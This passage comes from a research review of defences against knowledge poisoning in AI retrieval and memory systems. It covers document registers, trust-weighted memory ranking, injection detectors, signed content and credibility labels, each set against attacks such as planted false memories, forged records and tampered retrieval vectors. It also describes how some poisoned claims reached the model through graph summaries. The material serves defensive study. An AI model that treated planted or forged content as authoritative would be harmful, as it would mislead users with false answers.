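| Register and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Register and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
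| Graph and answer checks | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 26% |

The last figure is an estimate from the overall totals. The register doubled accuracy on attacked questions without causing refusals. With all three layers, the attack never succeeded, but the system declined to answer four in five attacked questions.

The answer check never identified a contradiction. It withheld answers because it couldn't confirm them. This was partly because LightRAG reports only which file an answer came from, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half the questions, and the attack disputed which rule applied without contradicting any number in the table.

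Attacks rewritten to evade each layer did no better. None got a passage past the register, which is unsurprising because the register doesn't depend on wording, and an attacker would have to get a file approved. Each attack was a single attempt, with no revision of the text after a failure.

The layers faced only the graph attack and its variants. He never tested the register against the text attack or the false amendments.

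### False content that arrived through the graph

The register kept planted text from reaching the model directly. In one test, none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model on attacked questions came from the 360 planted documents. Yet with the register alone, the attack still succeeded in five of 216 trials.

The graph descriptions explain at least some of these successes. In a later run, He inspected everything the model received for two questions on which the attack had got past the register. In all six inspections, the false claim appeared in the graph descriptions but not in the passages.

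LightRAG writes its descriptions when it adds a document to the collection, and it can merge material from several documents without recording which one supplied each statement. The register removed the planted passages only when a user asked a question, after the false claims had entered the graph. He therefore recommends applying the register before indexing. The same precaution makes sense for any agent that summarises pages and keeps the summaries.

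### Forged documents and lawful amendments

A register can't distinguish a forged new document from a lawful amendment that nobody has added yet, because neither has a listed hash. To measure the effect of this limitation, He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and wrote 20 questions that depended on it.

| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 of 20 |
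| In the collection but not on the register | 17 of 20 |
| In the collection and on the register | 16 of 20 |

Leaving the amendment off the register appeared not to lower the score, but only because the amendment reached the model by the same route as the false claims. Its distinctive wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where it could be traced, and never in the passages. Applying the register before indexing would close that route. An unregistered amendment would then not reach the model, and the score would probably fall to about 3 of 20.

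Somebody would therefore have to register genuine amendments promptly. He recommends an authenticated and logged process. A register is practical for building regulations because one government publishes them, but a general search agent would need entries for every ferry board and its contractors.

A genuine document may also not be in force yet. On two larger collections with real amendments, the system answered five questions about rules due to take effect 18 days later, and in one answer it presented the future rule as current. A useful register would therefore record the date each rule takes effect, as well as the four dates in the Westmere example.

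### Adding trust to similarity

An agent with persistent memory saves what it reads and searches those notes in later conversations, so one false page can affect many answers. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested trust labels in Aegis, a memory system developed by Karunanidhi's own company. Each label records the channel a memory came through, not whether the memory is true. Aegis rates the user's own statements "internal" or higher, and rates web pages, tool results and messages from other agents "untrusted".

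When the agent searches its memory, Aegis ranks each memory $m$ for a question $q$ by a score. Without its terms for age, past usefulness and other metadata, the formula is

$$\mathrm{score}(m)=w_s\,\mathrm{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the question and the memory, and $\tau$ is 0.7 for an internal memory and 0 for an untrusted one. The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust count. By default they were 0.60 and 0.15. Karunanidhi also tried 0.45 and 0.35.

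In one test case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted memory gives the number as 15. Suppose the true memory has a similarity of 0.50 to the question, and the planted one has 0.82 because it copies the question's wording. These two values are invented, but Karunanidhi measured the same 0.32 gap in favor of the planted memories.

| Memory | Default weights | Stronger trust weight |
|---|---|---|
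| True, internal | 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405 | 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.470 |
| False, untrusted | 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.492 | 0.45 × 0.82 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.369 |

The false memory ranks first with the default weights, and the true one with the stronger trust weight. In general, an untrusted memory outranks an internal one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

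which is 0.175 with the default weights and 0.544 with the stronger trust weight.

The stronger weight has the same effect when the untrusted memory is true. Suppose the correct number came from a web page with a similarity of 0.82, and the internal memory at 0.50 is an unrelated remark about music. The scores don't change, so the remark ranks above the answer. To outrank the remark, the web page would need a similarity above 1.04, but the maximum is 1.

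### What the trust weight did to accuracy

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark built from long chat histories. For each question, the attacker planted three short false exchanges, which made up 1.2% of all memories. The agent answered from the 15 highest-ranked memories. Without an attack, it was right 85.0% of the time.

| Which memories were untrusted | False memories planted | Accuracy, no trust weight | Accuracy, default weight | Accuracy, stronger weight |
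|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false ones | Yes | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The false ones and about 20% of the harmless ones | Yes | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| The ones containing the true answer | No | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The default weight made no significant difference, as expected from the formula. The stronger weight helped in the second test even though about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. None of those harmless memories contained an answer, so excluding them removed distractions without losing any answers. Karunanidhi calls the 70% an upper bound for this reason. Fewer distractions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference from 47.5% in the first test, and the paper contains no other explanation.

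In the third test, no memory containing the answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually answered that it didn't know, which is less harmful than a false answer. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so if a tenth of the evidence arrived through untrusted channels, the agent would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

The third test is the most relevant to a retrieval agent. Aegis treats all web content as untrusted, so the ferry board's real page and a forged log would get the same label. The trust weight couldn't rank the real page above the forgery, but an unrelated remark by the user could outrank both. Distinguishing the two pages would require a label for each publisher.

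The stronger weight was also less effective against planted memories than against genuine but untrusted ones. Planted memories still made up 8.8% of what the model read in the first test, while no genuine untrusted memory got through in the other two. The planted memories probably got through because they copied the question's wording.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted, but hasn't built or tested this. The limit would have to be strict, since false memories filled only three of the 15 places (20%) without a trust weight. It might also keep a planted memory and remove honest ones, if the planted one is the best match among the untrusted memories.

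A language model wrote the false memories in one pass, without revising them in response to what the system retrieved. Karunanidhi therefore treats the damage as a minimum and the defence's benefit as a maximum. The attack did have one unusual advantage, because the model knew both the question and the true answer.

The tests also assume that every label is correct. Karunanidhi cites Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory against Poisoning* (2026), which argues that an attacker can turn an untrusted statement into a trusted one, for example by getting the agent to summarise it. LightRAG's graph has a similar weakness, because its descriptions also don't preserve the source of their content.

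### False alarms from content detectors

Aegis screens the content of each memory before saving it, but the screening refused none of the 360 false memories. To show that the screening wasn't simply weak, Karunanidhi compared it with other prompt-injection detectors. The false alarms below come from NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks.

| Detector | Direct injections caught | Injections in tool results caught | Harmless texts flagged |
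|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis without a language model | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |

The version of Aegis with the 83.2% detection rate flagged 3.5% of the harmless texts, far below 42.8%. The paper's summary pairs that detection rate with the 1.5% false-alarm rate of a different version. When Aegis ran without a language model, everything it caught in tool results came from its check for passwords and other secrets.

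A detector with a 42.8% false-alarm rate could exclude many genuine records that discuss security. A rate of 1.5% is much less disruptive, but neither figure measures how often the detectors would flag ordinary committee minutes.

### Search rank as a sign of reliability

A web search agent has the search engine's ranking to go on, but no register of everything it might read. *ReliabilityRAG* uses the ranking to settle disagreements between pages. As in RobustRAG, the model answers from each page separately. A second model then marks contradictions between the answers, and the system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.

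If the agent finds only an old FAQ naming Alderpay and a log naming Birchpay, each forms a group of one, and search rank breaks the tie. Rank is a poor tiebreaker here because it mostly reflects relevance and general standing rather than authority over the board's payments, a weakness the WARP attack exploits.

The main guarantee in *ReliabilityRAG* assumes that the second model is accurate enough at spotting contradictions and that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved pages. An attacker writing about an obscure decision could easily control more than a fifth of the pages.

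### Proposals for the open web

Other proposals would give agents better evidence about where a page came from, or about the decision it reports.

| Proposal | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed content | The holder of a particular key published this exact text | Whether the recorded decision occurred |
| Publisher verification | The key belongs to a named organisation | Whether that organisation is entitled to report the decision |
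| Credibility notes | Somebody gave the source a certain rating | Whether the rating is right, and whether the model will use it properly |
| Confirmation with the named institution | The institution stands by the record | Whether the agent reached the right office, and whether that office will answer |

Bandara and colleagues combine registers and trust labels. In their proposal, each page carries a certificate with the publisher's verified identity, a hash of the text, and links to the certificates of the sources it used. An agent could then detect a copy altered after publication, or trace a memo back to the minutes it cites.

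The proposal states that a publisher can sign a false declaration. The signature links the falsehood to the publisher, and others can then stop trusting the publisher's key. That may deter an established institution, but an attacker who creates a new company for each forgery has little reputation to lose. Agents would also encounter many unsigned pages while publishers were adopting the system.

A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the parts of a signed file agree with one another. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies signed updates for devices that answer questions offline. Each update contains passages of text and the vectors used to retrieve them. An insider with a valid key can leave the text harmless but change the vectors so the device retrieves the wrong passage. On a Raspberry Pi, this reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%, even though the device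 recalculated the vectors and rejected any that differed too much from its own results.

A stricter comparison of the vectors closed that gap, because the device had the text and could work out the correct vectors from it. The device can't check a signed minute this way, because the meeting isn't in the file. An insider at the ferry board could sign a record of a decision the board never made.

Publisher verification has a different gap, since a certificate might prove that a company called Westmere Payments published the implementation log, but not that the board employs the company. To check that, the agent would need confirmation from the board, an official page for comparison (as in the DeBank test), or a rule about who may make such claims (like the standing check for software packages).

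### Credibility notes

A credibility note labels a source's reliability and leaves the model to decide how to use it. In an experiment in *GraphRAG under Fire* (2026), such labels greatly reduced an attack's success rate, from 89.2% to 45.7%, but nearly half the attacks still worked.

Models don't always follow these notes. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one, but none kept that source out of its summaries entirely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer. Both models shifted substantially towards that answer, even when told the predictor was no better than chance or always wrong.

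*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer from a source with a stated reliability.

| Model | Source "20% reliable" | Source "50% reliable" | Source "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |

These two models rarely followed a low-rated source, which is more encouraging than the previous result. The two findings are compatible because a small shift towards an answer may not change the model's choice. GPT-5.4's behaviour changed little with the rating, and Qwen3-32B followed low-rated and high-rated sources about equally often. An operator would therefore need to test notes on the model in use.

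If an attacker got a forged record onto a site rated 90% reliable, the rating could make some models much more likely to accept the record. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that reliability ratings should not decide a verdict, partly because people can dispute them, and warns that an attacker may control the labels. At a minimum, the software should keep its reliability ratings separate from the page's text, so that a page can't supply its own.

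### Asking the institution

Asking the named institution provides evidence about the decision itself. He recommends checking any answer that announces an amendment against the official source before acting on it. This is fairly easy for building regulations, because the government publishes amendments. For an unpublished decision, the agent or its user would have to contact the institution, using contact details from somewhere other than the suspicious page.

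None of these experiments measured how often institutions reply or how accurate their replies are. The person who answers might not know about a recent decision, and a hospital's purchasing office might refuse to say whether it has dropped a supplier. The agent should then report the claim as unconfirmed, even if the record has a valid signature and comes from a highly rated site.
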